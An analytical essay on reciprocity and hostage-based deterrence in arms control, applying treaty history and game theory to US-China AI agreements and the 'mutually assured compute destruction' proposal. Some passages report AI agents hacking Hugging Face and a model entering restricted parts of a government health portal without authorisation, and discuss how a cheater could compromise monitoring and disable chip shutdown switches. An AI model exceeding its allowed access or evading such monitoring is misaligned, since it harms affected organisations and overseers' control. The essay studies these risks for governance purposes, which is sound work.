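The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986). Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value in a set order, as when two governments each scrap one missile a week. A state practicing diffuse reciprocity does its share for a group and trusts the others to do theirs over time, as members of an old alliance do. Diffuse reciprocity tolerates delays and unequal contributions, but a partner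 can easily exploit it. Rivals therefore tend to insist on specific reciprocity and then to quarrel over whether an exchange was equal.

### Tit-for-tat and false alarms

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It came first among 14 entries, and again among 62 in a second tournament whose entrants knew the earlier result. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it won overall because it reached steady cooperation with so many opponents.

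This works only if the players expect to meet again. Let d be the probability of another round. If a breach would lead to permanent racing, complying pays when d is at least (T − C) / (T − R), the same fraction that set the minimum chance of detection in Gan's model. But tit-for-tat goes back to complying as soon as the cheater does, so a government might also cheat every other round and put up with the reprisals in between. Preventing that requires

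d ≥ (T − C) / (C − S).

With Gan's main figures (T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6), d must be at least 37%. If T were 10, d would have to be at least 395%, which is impossible, so tit-for-tat cannot deter a breach that valuable.

Mistakes can also trap two compliant governments in a cycle of retaliation. Suppose both are playing tit-for-tat, and one side's inspectors wrongly report a breach. That side retaliates in the next round. The other retaliates in the round after, when the first has gone back to complying. The two then take turns punishing each other until a second mistake either restores cooperation or sets off continuous racing. If mistakes keep happening, however rarely, each of the four possible outcomes will occur a quarter of the time in the long run. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, each side averages 2.25, compared with 3 for steady compliance and 2 for an open race. A data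 centre that produced 11 false alarms a year, as in the earlier example of daily audits, would cause a reprisal almost every month.

Generous tit-for-tat limits the reprisals that follow a false alarm by overlooking some breaches. A player who sees a breach complies anyway with probability g, and the chain of reprisals ends the first time either player does so. A false alarm therefore leads to (1 − g)/g reprisals on average, which is nine if g is 10% and one if g is 50%.

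Too much forgiveness invites cheating. A government that cheats once and then complies gains T − C, and afterwards loses C − S if the other side retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. A government that always cheats gets T whenever the other side forgives and R whenever it does not. In a relationship with no foreseeable end, neither plan pays as long as

g ≤ the smaller of 1 − (T − C)/(C − S) and (C − R)/(T − R).

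The limit is 50% with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and 63% with Gan's figures. It falls as T rises and reaches zero when T is 4.4. Beyond that point, a government cannot safely overlook even one alarm, and retaliation in kind, even if certain, is too weak to deter cheating.

If an AI breach could bring lasting dominance, T is very large, and there may be no later round to retaliate in. Negotiators can reduce T by dividing an agreement into small steps, so that no single breach gains much. Governments can also investigate an alarm before responding, if the response window is long enough.

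In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod studied another repair, contrition, in which a player that has breached by accident accepts one reprisal without retaliating. Contrition would suit a government that did not know one of its companies had trained a forbidden model. It does not help when inspectors have accused an innocent party, because that party has no breach to make up for.

### How treaties express the condition

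Treaty drafters can make a duty conditional from the start. Many treaties take effect only when certain states have ratified them, so no state has to comply alone. However, this also lets each of those states block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, is still not in force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets parties suspend or end a treaty after a "material" breach, meaning that a party has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its purpose. If the treaty has only two parties, the injured party may suspend or end it in whole or in part. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement. Any other party may also suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament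 would under a disarmament treaty. A party that invokes Article 60 must give the others three months to object, except in cases of special urgency.

Withdrawal clauses add a notice period, typically three or six months in nuclear treaties. A period that long would use up much of the time available in an AI agreement. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from month 24 catches up in less than six months.

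Drafters can also decide in advance what happens after a breach, so that nobody has to negotiate a penalty during a crisis. The naval treaties of the 1930s and the Iran nuclear deal did this in different ways.

### The interwar naval treaties

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy fixed the total tonnage of their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. That gave the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. With a few exceptions, they also agreed to build no new battleships for ten years. Japan accepted the smaller share partly because the United States could have outbuilt it in a race, and partly because the Americans and British promised not to add to the fortifications at their bases in the western Pacific.

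The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and the signatories were soon competing to build them. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. Britain feared that the French and Italian navies would overtake its own while it kept its promise to the United States and Japan.

Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, known as the escalator clause, let a member exceed its limit if shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty threatened its security. The member first had to tell the others how much extra tonnage it needed and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase. In 1936 Britain used the clause to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap. The increase covered one class of ship and a stated amount, and the rest of the treaty stayed in force.

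Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 and was free of the limits from the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty with escalator clauses of its own. It restricted battleship guns to 14 inches unless Japan refused to accept the same limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the Americans put 16-inch guns on their next two battleships. In 1938, after Japan would not disclose its building plans, the three governments raised the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. They still underestimated Japan, which had begun building the 64,000-ton *Yamato* in November 1937.

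The mistake was tolerable because the *Yamato* took four years to build. Reciprocity held for more than a decade under similar conditions, in which one breach could not have won a war and the other navies would have had years to respond. Japan's leaders kept to the agreed ratio only as long as they thought it better than an arms race.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran gave up about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and about 98% of its enriched uranium. Under the agreement, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms for 15 years, enriched to at most 3.67%, far below weapons grade.

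Negotiators set the limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to give the other parties a specific amount of time to respond if Iran broke them. Before the deal, American officials estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. Under the limits, it would need at least a year. The other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions only after the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed, in January 2016, that Iran had removed the required equipment.

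The penalty for a breach was "snapback", the automatic return of United Nations sanctions. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions in the Security Council, so Resolution 2231 had the Council vote on continuing the sanctions relief instead. Once a participant complained of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

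The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. The deal's snapback provision could restore sanctions only on Iran, so Iran could respond only by ceasing to meet its own commitments. It waited a year and then exceeded the limits in small, announced steps about 60 days apart. It offered to reverse them if European governments made up for its lost trade, but they could not. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, and by mid-2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level and needed only a week or two to make the material for a bomb.

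In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but most Security Council members held that it had lost that right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the option expired. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) refers to a later American war with Iran that greatly reduced shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

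Snapback overcame the veto, but only six years after Iran first exceeded a limit. An automatic penalty still needs a government willing to start it, and the Europeans held back in the hope of reviving the deal. The threat was also much weaker by then, because American sanctions had already cut off most of Iran's trade. The one-year margin worked better. It lasted as long as Iran kept to the limits, and Iran took years to eliminate it completely.

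### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each from 2018. Russia, which had already stopped inspections, suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. In March it withheld the data the two countries exchanged twice a year, and in June it stopped reporting the movements of its missiles and barred Russian inspectors. It described these steps as reversible countermeasures meant to bring Russia back into compliance, and said it too would respect the limits.

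Russia did not resume its participation in New START, but neither government built up its forces in response to the other's suspension, and both kept giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. Because the United States had responded in kind, the dispute stayed limited to information, the part of the treaty that Russia had stopped honouring. Without that information, the US State Department reported in early 2025 that it could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed below 1,550 warheads throughout the previous year, and that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number. The United States could tolerate this uncertainty because a few extra warheads would have gained Russia little.

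In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. China has little reason to accept, with just over 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the other two. Equal limits would require enormous American and Russian cuts or allow an enormous Chinese build-up, and a ratio like that of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty would give China a lower limit than the other two, as it did Japan.

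Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. They announced no arms control talks, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### What governments could make reciprocal in AI

The most direct use of reciprocity in AI is a matched pause, in which each country stops training stronger models for as long as the other does. The closest precedent is the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret. The United States tested underground two weeks later but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests.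 The Soviet lead was not decisive, but in an AI pause, eight months could be longer than the entire time available to respond. Each side would therefore need to keep its programme ready to restart, even though that readiness would alarm the other.

An escalator clause would allow a smaller response than a full restart. Suppose members of the halt agreement are keeping to its limit of 10^24 operations when a country outside it trains a model with four times as many. Members could raise their own limit to 4 × 10^24 and keep every other rule. But each use of the clause moves everyone closer to the systems the agreement was meant to prevent, and a government that regrets joining might welcome an excuse to raise the limit.

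Speed is another difficulty. The *Yamato* took four years to build, whereas 30,000 H100 chips can complete a training run at the limit in about a day. The clause would work better if it applied to things that take months and leave traces, such as new data centres or deliveries of chips. Members could then respond before the outsider started training.

Matched safety research, which extends cooperation in Gan's model, fits tit-for-tat less well. If China failed to do its share, the United States would gain nothing by cutting its own, because that would put Americans in more danger too. A better response would be to stop sharing results, or to shorten a pause that the research was supposed to justify. Suspending any reciprocal duty has to hurt the cheater more than it hurts the other side.

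Incident warnings are a promising place to start. Each government would promise to tell the other when one of its AI systems escaped control or attacked something abroad. Concealing one incident would not bring breakout, so T is small and the other side could forgive a lapse. Each side could also build a record over many rounds. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, some 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, an American developer, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face without human direction. If they had hacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing could have mistaken the accident for an American attack.

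The weakness is that a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether nothing happened or its rival concealed an incident. Companies may also fail to tell their own governments in time. In June 2026 another OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government health portal. Australia, an American ally, learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A duty on governments to warn each other would therefore need a matching duty on companies to report to their governments, with a deadline that runs from when the company discovers the incident.

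### The US-China talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into disputes over trade. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

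Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in mid-May but did not formalise it. US Treasury Secretary Bessent then spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would talk. They held the first session in September during trade negotiations in the United States, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry.

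On 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. Relations were poor at the time. On 8 September, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a system would require the governments to recognise shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. Earlier hotlines have a discouraging record. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

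At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. In the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council promised it "in November 2026". The Americans also called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither text defined an incident or described what a notification should contain.

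Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither topic.

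Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account mentions neither a new round of the dialogue nor progress on the channel. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the presidents' understanding on human involvement in military decisions would work.

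On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described the round as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the round took place. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of this amounts to specific reciprocity yet. Neither side has accepted a duty precise enough for the other to identify a breach, let alone suspend a matching duty in response. The military understanding resembles a November 2024 statement in which President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for the policy, and they negotiated only when and how to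 announce it.

### Parallel steps or agreed pacing

Some analysts think governments should aim only for "AI safety in parallel" at present. Sheehan (2026) uses this term in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. Each country makes its own AI safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange methods for testing models and containing dangers. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and thinks enforceable ones are probably out of reach for now.

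Part of Sheehan's case is that nobody knows how to keep AI safe as it becomes more powerful, so it matters more that both countries get better at it than that they do the same things. Some methods for detecting a dangerous ability also help developers build it, so governments would have to be selective about what they share. Sheehan's example of a technique worth sharing even with an adversary is one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

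The exchanges would also show each side how seriously the other takes a danger. If a Chinese official claimed to be testing for a risk, an American counterpart would not have to take the claim on trust, because detailed questions would soon show whether anyone had thought about it. Sheehan expects that without such contact, leaders on each side will assume the other is racing recklessly. In an assurance game, correcting that assumption could be enough to make restraint worthwhile.

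MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, agree that the talks should not be a negotiation. They would limit the talks to a short list of technical risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and exclude American controls on chip exports. Sheehan also rejects trading American chips for Chinese safety measures, because officials who regard safety as a concession will pursue it half-heartedly. The American and Chinese governments, however, held their first AI session within trade negotiations.

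The parallel approach works only for measures that a country would want even if its rival did nothing. Testing models before release and securing them against theft probably qualify. A government that sees AI as a prisoner's dilemma would not want a long pause on those terms, because pausing alone would give it S, its worst outcome. Sheehan concedes that the approach might not be enough if the technology develops in certain ways.

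In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that would constrain Chinese development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also favours stricter export controls, so supporting a negotiated limit need not mean supporting a softer policy towards China.

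In September, Amodei called for a slowdown but warned that the United States and other countries would be in serious danger if China took the lead, as Lim and Kok report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that American developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Chinese developers did not wait, two or three such delays could use up a six-month lead. The United States could adopt the first delay alone at little risk, but each further delay would depend more on what China did.

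The parallel approach better matches what the two governments can do now. They have not yet defined an incident, which is much easier than defining a permitted training run. But information alone will not deter a government that expects to gain from an unanswered breach, and exchanges that revealed a narrow gap between the two countries could make both less careful. The talks would contribute more to a later agreement if the governments used them to work on things a treaty would need anyway, such as a threshold for warnings and a joint test of monitoring equipment.

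A conditional promise could connect the two approaches. In June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months later. An American president could likewise order a 60-day delay between generations of models and extend it only if China adopted one too. Kennedy could safely make his promise because instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect an atmospheric explosion, but no sensor outside China can show whether a developer there is using its newest model to build the next.

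## Assets placed within a rival's reach

Retaliation in later rounds will not deter a government that expects a single breach to settle the contest. A hostage, meaning an asset placed within a rival's reach, might deter it because, before any breach, the government gives its rival the means to punish it. In the earlier example with T = 10, a hostage worth 6 cut the required chance of detection from 83% to 50%.

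The practice is much older than arms control, and it has often failed. In 1526 King Francis I of France, a prisoner of the Emperor Charles V, promised to give up Burgundy in return for his freedom and sent two young sons to Spain as security. Francis repudiated the treaty within months. Charles held the boys for about four years, then returned them for a ransom. Burgundy mattered more to Francis than the boys' liberty, and Charles had nothing to gain by killing them. An asset held as security today must be valuable enough to deter cheating, and its holder must be willing to carry out the threat against it.

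### What makes a good hostage

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why anyone would volunteer for such exposure. He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but expects the victim to go to the police. The victim promises silence, but will have reason to talk once free. If the victim confesses a shameful secret, the promise becomes believable, because the kidnapper can reveal the secret if the victim talks. A victim with no such secret could do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper. Schelling saw nuclear deterrence similarly, as an exchange of hostages in which each superpower's population stayed within range of the other's missiles.

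Oliver Williamson, another economist, argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that a hostage should be valuable to the giver but worth almost nothing to the holder. Suppose a supplier builds a plant that is useful to only one customer and loses its investment if the customer cancels. A customer that posts a hostage worth as much as that investment has a reason not to cancel lightly. But a supplier that would rather have the hostage than the contract might provoke a cancellation or falsely claim one. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one as a hostage, because the captor will be less tempted to keep her.

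The more a government would lose by seizing a hostage, the more valuable the hostage can safely be to it. If one government gives a hostage and its rival gives nothing, seizing the asset ends the agreement and the rival falls from C = 2.5 to R = 1, a loss of 1.5. Seizure therefore benefits the rival if it values the asset at more than 1.5, only a quarter of the 6 it is worth to its owner. If both governments give hostages worth 6, the rival also loses its own asset, so seizure is worthwhile only if it values the other government's asset at more than 7.5. Exchanging hostages is therefore much safer than giving one, but if the rival can first rescue or defend its own asset, the threshold falls back to 1.5.

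### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities even after suffering a surprise attack. American officials feared that missile defences would upset this balance. A country with good defences might strike first and rely on them to stop its rival's few remaining missiles, so the rival would build more missiles to overwhelm them. In 1967 the US Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, put this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who objected that defensive weapons save lives.

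Five years later the Soviet Union accepted the argument. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 forbade nationwide missile defences. Each country could defend two sites, its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States finished one in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months. Each country also had to place new early-warning radars at the edge of its territory, facing outward, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior.

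The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a clear breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials said it would track spacecraft and admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States complained for six years but stayed in the treaty. It could safely wait because one unfinished radar gave the Soviet Union no usable defence, and a full system would have taken years to build in plain view.

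In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and smaller hostile states. Russia called the decision a mistake. When the treaty ended in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never taken effect. It did little else at first, since a few interceptors could not stop its thousands of warheads.

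Neither country built a nationwide defence during the treaty's 30 years, so rivals can stay deliberately vulnerable to each other for a long time. The treaty was an easy test in some respects, however. Interceptors worked poorly and cost more than the extra warheads needed to overwhelm them, so both governments gave up a defence they could barely have built. Both sides also kept adding warheads until the late 1980s, despite the treaty.

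Cities were also close to ideal hostages. Their own countries valued them immensely, and an attacker gained almost nothing by destroying them, because the victim's submarines could still retaliate. The cities were already exposed, so the treaty only had to keep them that way. Governments that wanted to use AI data centres as hostages would first have to expose them, and their rivals would very much like to own those data centres.

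### How mutually assured compute destruction would work

Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is the AI Futures Project's proposal that each side be able to destroy or switch off the other's data centres if the agreement fails. It belongs to Plan A, which slows AI research but lets the world keep building data centres. If the deal collapsed after several years, a new race would therefore start with far more compute than the old one had. To prevent this, the parties would destroy the data centres built since the deal and return to roughly where they started. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), presenting an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, list this reversibility among the plan's four main principles.

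Under the arrangement, the United States builds nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other, and stop working if the messages stop. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that both governments would have access to switches that destroy the new sites. The swapped locations are a crude backup in case somebody has sabotaged the switches. If a conflict began, each army could quickly overrun the other side's data centres, and Kokotajlo expects that the owners would wreck their machines before the enemy arrived.

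Placing only data centres within a rival's reach is not enough, because a country that kept its chip factories and a large robot workforce could soon replace them. Plan A therefore also puts factories and robots in special economic zones, which all parties would monitor and the rival could destroy. Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten gives unequal growth as another reason for the zones. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, its size relative to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years, and the United States could crush China without breaking any rule about AI.

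If China detected an American breach, it would withhold its messages and destroy the American sites. The United States could do the same to the Chinese sites if it detected a Chinese breach. Each country would keep a reserve of chips equal to what it had before the deal.

The data centres held hostage under MACD contain most of the compute a cheater would use for a breakout, so losing them can reduce the value of a breach (T) as well as punish it. Kokotajlo describes the scheme as a fail-safe. Plan A could operate without it, but at greater risk. If the deal collapsed in a crisis over Taiwan, for example, each government might fire missiles at data centres in the other's territory. Kokotajlo thinks that destroying exposed sites outside both countries would be less likely to start a world war.

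### A faster race if the deal fails

Tom Davidson makes the best-developed criticism of MACD in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He compares the growing stock of chips to flammable material that a city piles up after stopping a fire at its gates.

In Plan A's scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and about a hundredfold again by 2040. Davidson, citing the AI Futures Project, assumes that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Kokotajlo's estimate on the podcast was about three times. That is close to the assumption in Gan's model, where quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research.

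| | Deal fails in 2033 | Deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with 2030 | about 100 times | about 10,000 times |
| Speed-up at fivefold per tenfold increase | 25 times | about 600 times |
| Length of an explosion that would have taken a year | about two weeks | less than a day |
| Speed-up at threefold per tenfold increase | about 9 times | about 80 times |
| Length of an explosion that would have taken a year | about six weeks | four or five days |

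The shortest of these times are hard to believe, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available. A project that did a year of research in a day would have to avoid nearly all such experiments. But even six weeks would leave much less time to respond than the months in Gan's main example.

Knowledge of dangerous algorithms would accumulate along with compute. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms, and the parties then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A defector could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also acquire the means to start an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to move first for fear that another would.

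How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If the present course is 99% likely to end in extinction, a failed deal that speeds up the race does little additional harm. But if the risk is 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent an intelligence explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

### Acting in time

MACD can prevent a fast race only if the other side notices the breach before the explosion ends. Davidson expects a capable cheater to prepare every step in advance. It would compromise the monitoring equipment, start the explosion in secret and keep copying the new models and research to a safe place. If its rival then destroyed the data centres, the cheater would begin the next race with a large head start. By then it might have millions of AI workers, each as capable as a human expert, to look for weaknesses in the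 monitoring. Davidson proposes training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, but engineers also need to look for weaknesses in order to repair them.

Destruction could also take too long. The cheater might have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips and could disrupt the rival's forces while landing troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests keeping the owner's armed forces out of the region around its data centres. That would help against an open landing but not against a hidden change to the chips, so the two methods of destruction would have to be independent.

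Davidson worries most that the wronged country would choose not to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each country from destroying the other. Under MACD, the same fear would discourage the wronged country from punishing the cheater. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or leave both countries' data centres standing and try to compete.

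Under the payoffs in the main example, the threat could be weak. If China carries it out, both countries lose their hostages and return to an open race, and China gets R − H, or 1 − 6 = −5. If China does nothing and the American project succeeds, China gets S, which is 0.6. The threat is believable only if China would value that defeat at less than −5. Larger hostages give the United States more to lose, but they also make China less willing to act because it would lose an equally large hostage of its own. If each hostage were worth 12, China would have to value defeat at less than −11 for the threat to be believable.

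A government that expected a runaway AI to kill everyone would accept a loss of 5 or 11. But Davidson points out that both governments would have to keep believing this for years, through changes of president and declining public support, and that a few days of doubt could be fatal. Companies would resist too. Nvidia persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and far more would be at stake here, since most of the physical economy might by then be in the exposed zones.

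Responding to cheating could worsen the injured side's position. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but the reserves in storage are still divided according to the old distribution, with 80% for the United States and 8% for China. If the two sides destroyed each other's compute and only the reserves remained, China would fall from more than half of American compute to a tenth of it. An American government that regretted the deal could therefore have a reason to start the destruction itself.

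Davidson's possible remedy is to give highly reliable AI systems authority, as the stock of compute grows, to bomb data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. That would make the threat believable, but no leader could stop a mistaken attack.

### Pre-emption and false alarms

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed assets can make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear submarines are hard to find, so a government that fears an attack can wait and still retaliate. Data centres in Mongolia could not survive an attack, so in a crisis their owner might rush to use them before losing them, and its rival might seize or destroy them first.

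The comparison with submarines is inexact because the United States could still destroy China's data centres after losing its own, using the American forces near Canada. Pre-emption benefits the attacker only if it can also save its own hostage, for example by defeating the forces around it or disabling the rival's switch. As in the earlier calculation, a successful rescue cuts the value at which seizure becomes worthwhile from 7.5 to 1.5. The main reasons to strike first are therefore a shutdown switch that fails and a site that its owner can defend, both of which MACD's designers would have to prevent anyway.

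A government might also use the switch for purposes unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy depends less on chips than America's does. China could then join the agreement, trigger mutual destruction and come out ahead. Beijing, in turn, might fear an unstable American president. Leaders would be accepting a definite danger from their greatest rival to reduce a vague one from AI.

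The same critic argues that MACD has no clear warning signal. Radar can detect nuclear missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can detect them, but the evidence of a forbidden AI project might be a judgement by experts who often disagree. The AI Futures Project replied that openness combined with MACD would improve on the present situation even without detailed rules for settling disputes, and invited proposals for better rules. It did not specify how certain a government should be before it destroys anything.

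A simple calculation shows why certainty matters. Let f be the probability that a compliant government loses its hostage wrongly at some point during the agreement. The loss ends the agreement too, so the government falls from C to R − H. Joining is worth (1 − f)C + f(R − H), and this is more than R only if

f < (C − R) / (C − R + H).

With C = 2.5, R = 1 and H = 6, the limit is 1.5/7.5, or 20%. At that point the agreement is worth 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same as an open race. Over ten years, the limit allows a risk of only about 2.2% a year. A larger hostage reduces the need for detection but lowers the limit further.

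| Value of the hostage | Chance of detection needed when T = 10 and there are no false alarms | Chance of wrongful loss at which joining is worth no more than racing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 33% |
| 6 | 50% | 20% |
| 12 | 36% | 11% |

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that may lose its hostage even if it complies has less reason to comply. With a hostage worth 6 and a 10% chance of wrongful loss, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 50% to 55%.

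Most alarms should lead only to an investigation. A data centre with 11 honest mismatches a year, as in the earlier auditing example, would have about 110 in a decade. To keep the total risk of wrongly destroying it below 20% over that decade, each mismatch would need less than about a one-in-500 chance of ending in destruction. Investigators could probably achieve that if they had weeks to work, but a two-week intelligence explosion would not leave them enough time.

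Under MACD, a government could lose its hostage even if nobody cheated or was suspected of cheating. In Kokotajlo's account, the parties destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down for any reason, which could include a quarrel over Taiwan. Plan A's designers put the chance of breakdown or serious decline within ten years at about half. If even half of those failures ended in destruction, the chance of losing a hostage would be about 25%, above the limit for a hostage worth 6. A government that feared a race more could accept a higher risk. If cooperation were worth 6 more to it than racing, instead of 1.5 more, the limit for the same hostage would be 50%.

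### Leaving less to destroy

Governments would have less need for such dangerous hostages if they stopped building the data centres. Davidson leans towards this approach, in which new chip factories and additional compute are banned and AI progresses slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, the race that resumed would then be slower.

The drawback would be less readable AI. A large model can reason in ordinary language that people can check, whereas a smaller model might have to reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. Better software would also leak to covert projects more easily than chips would. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but would begin with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments could build more compute later if they needed it, but if they had built too much, they would struggle to persuade anyone to destroy it.

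A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested dismantling the chip supply chain. The parties would destroy many existing chips, the most advanced factories and their equipment, and break up the teams with the necessary expertise. The commenter estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would give diplomats time to revive a failed agreement. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a covert project with 100,000 chips could become important if hardly any other chips remained, whereas it gains little while everyone else has millions.

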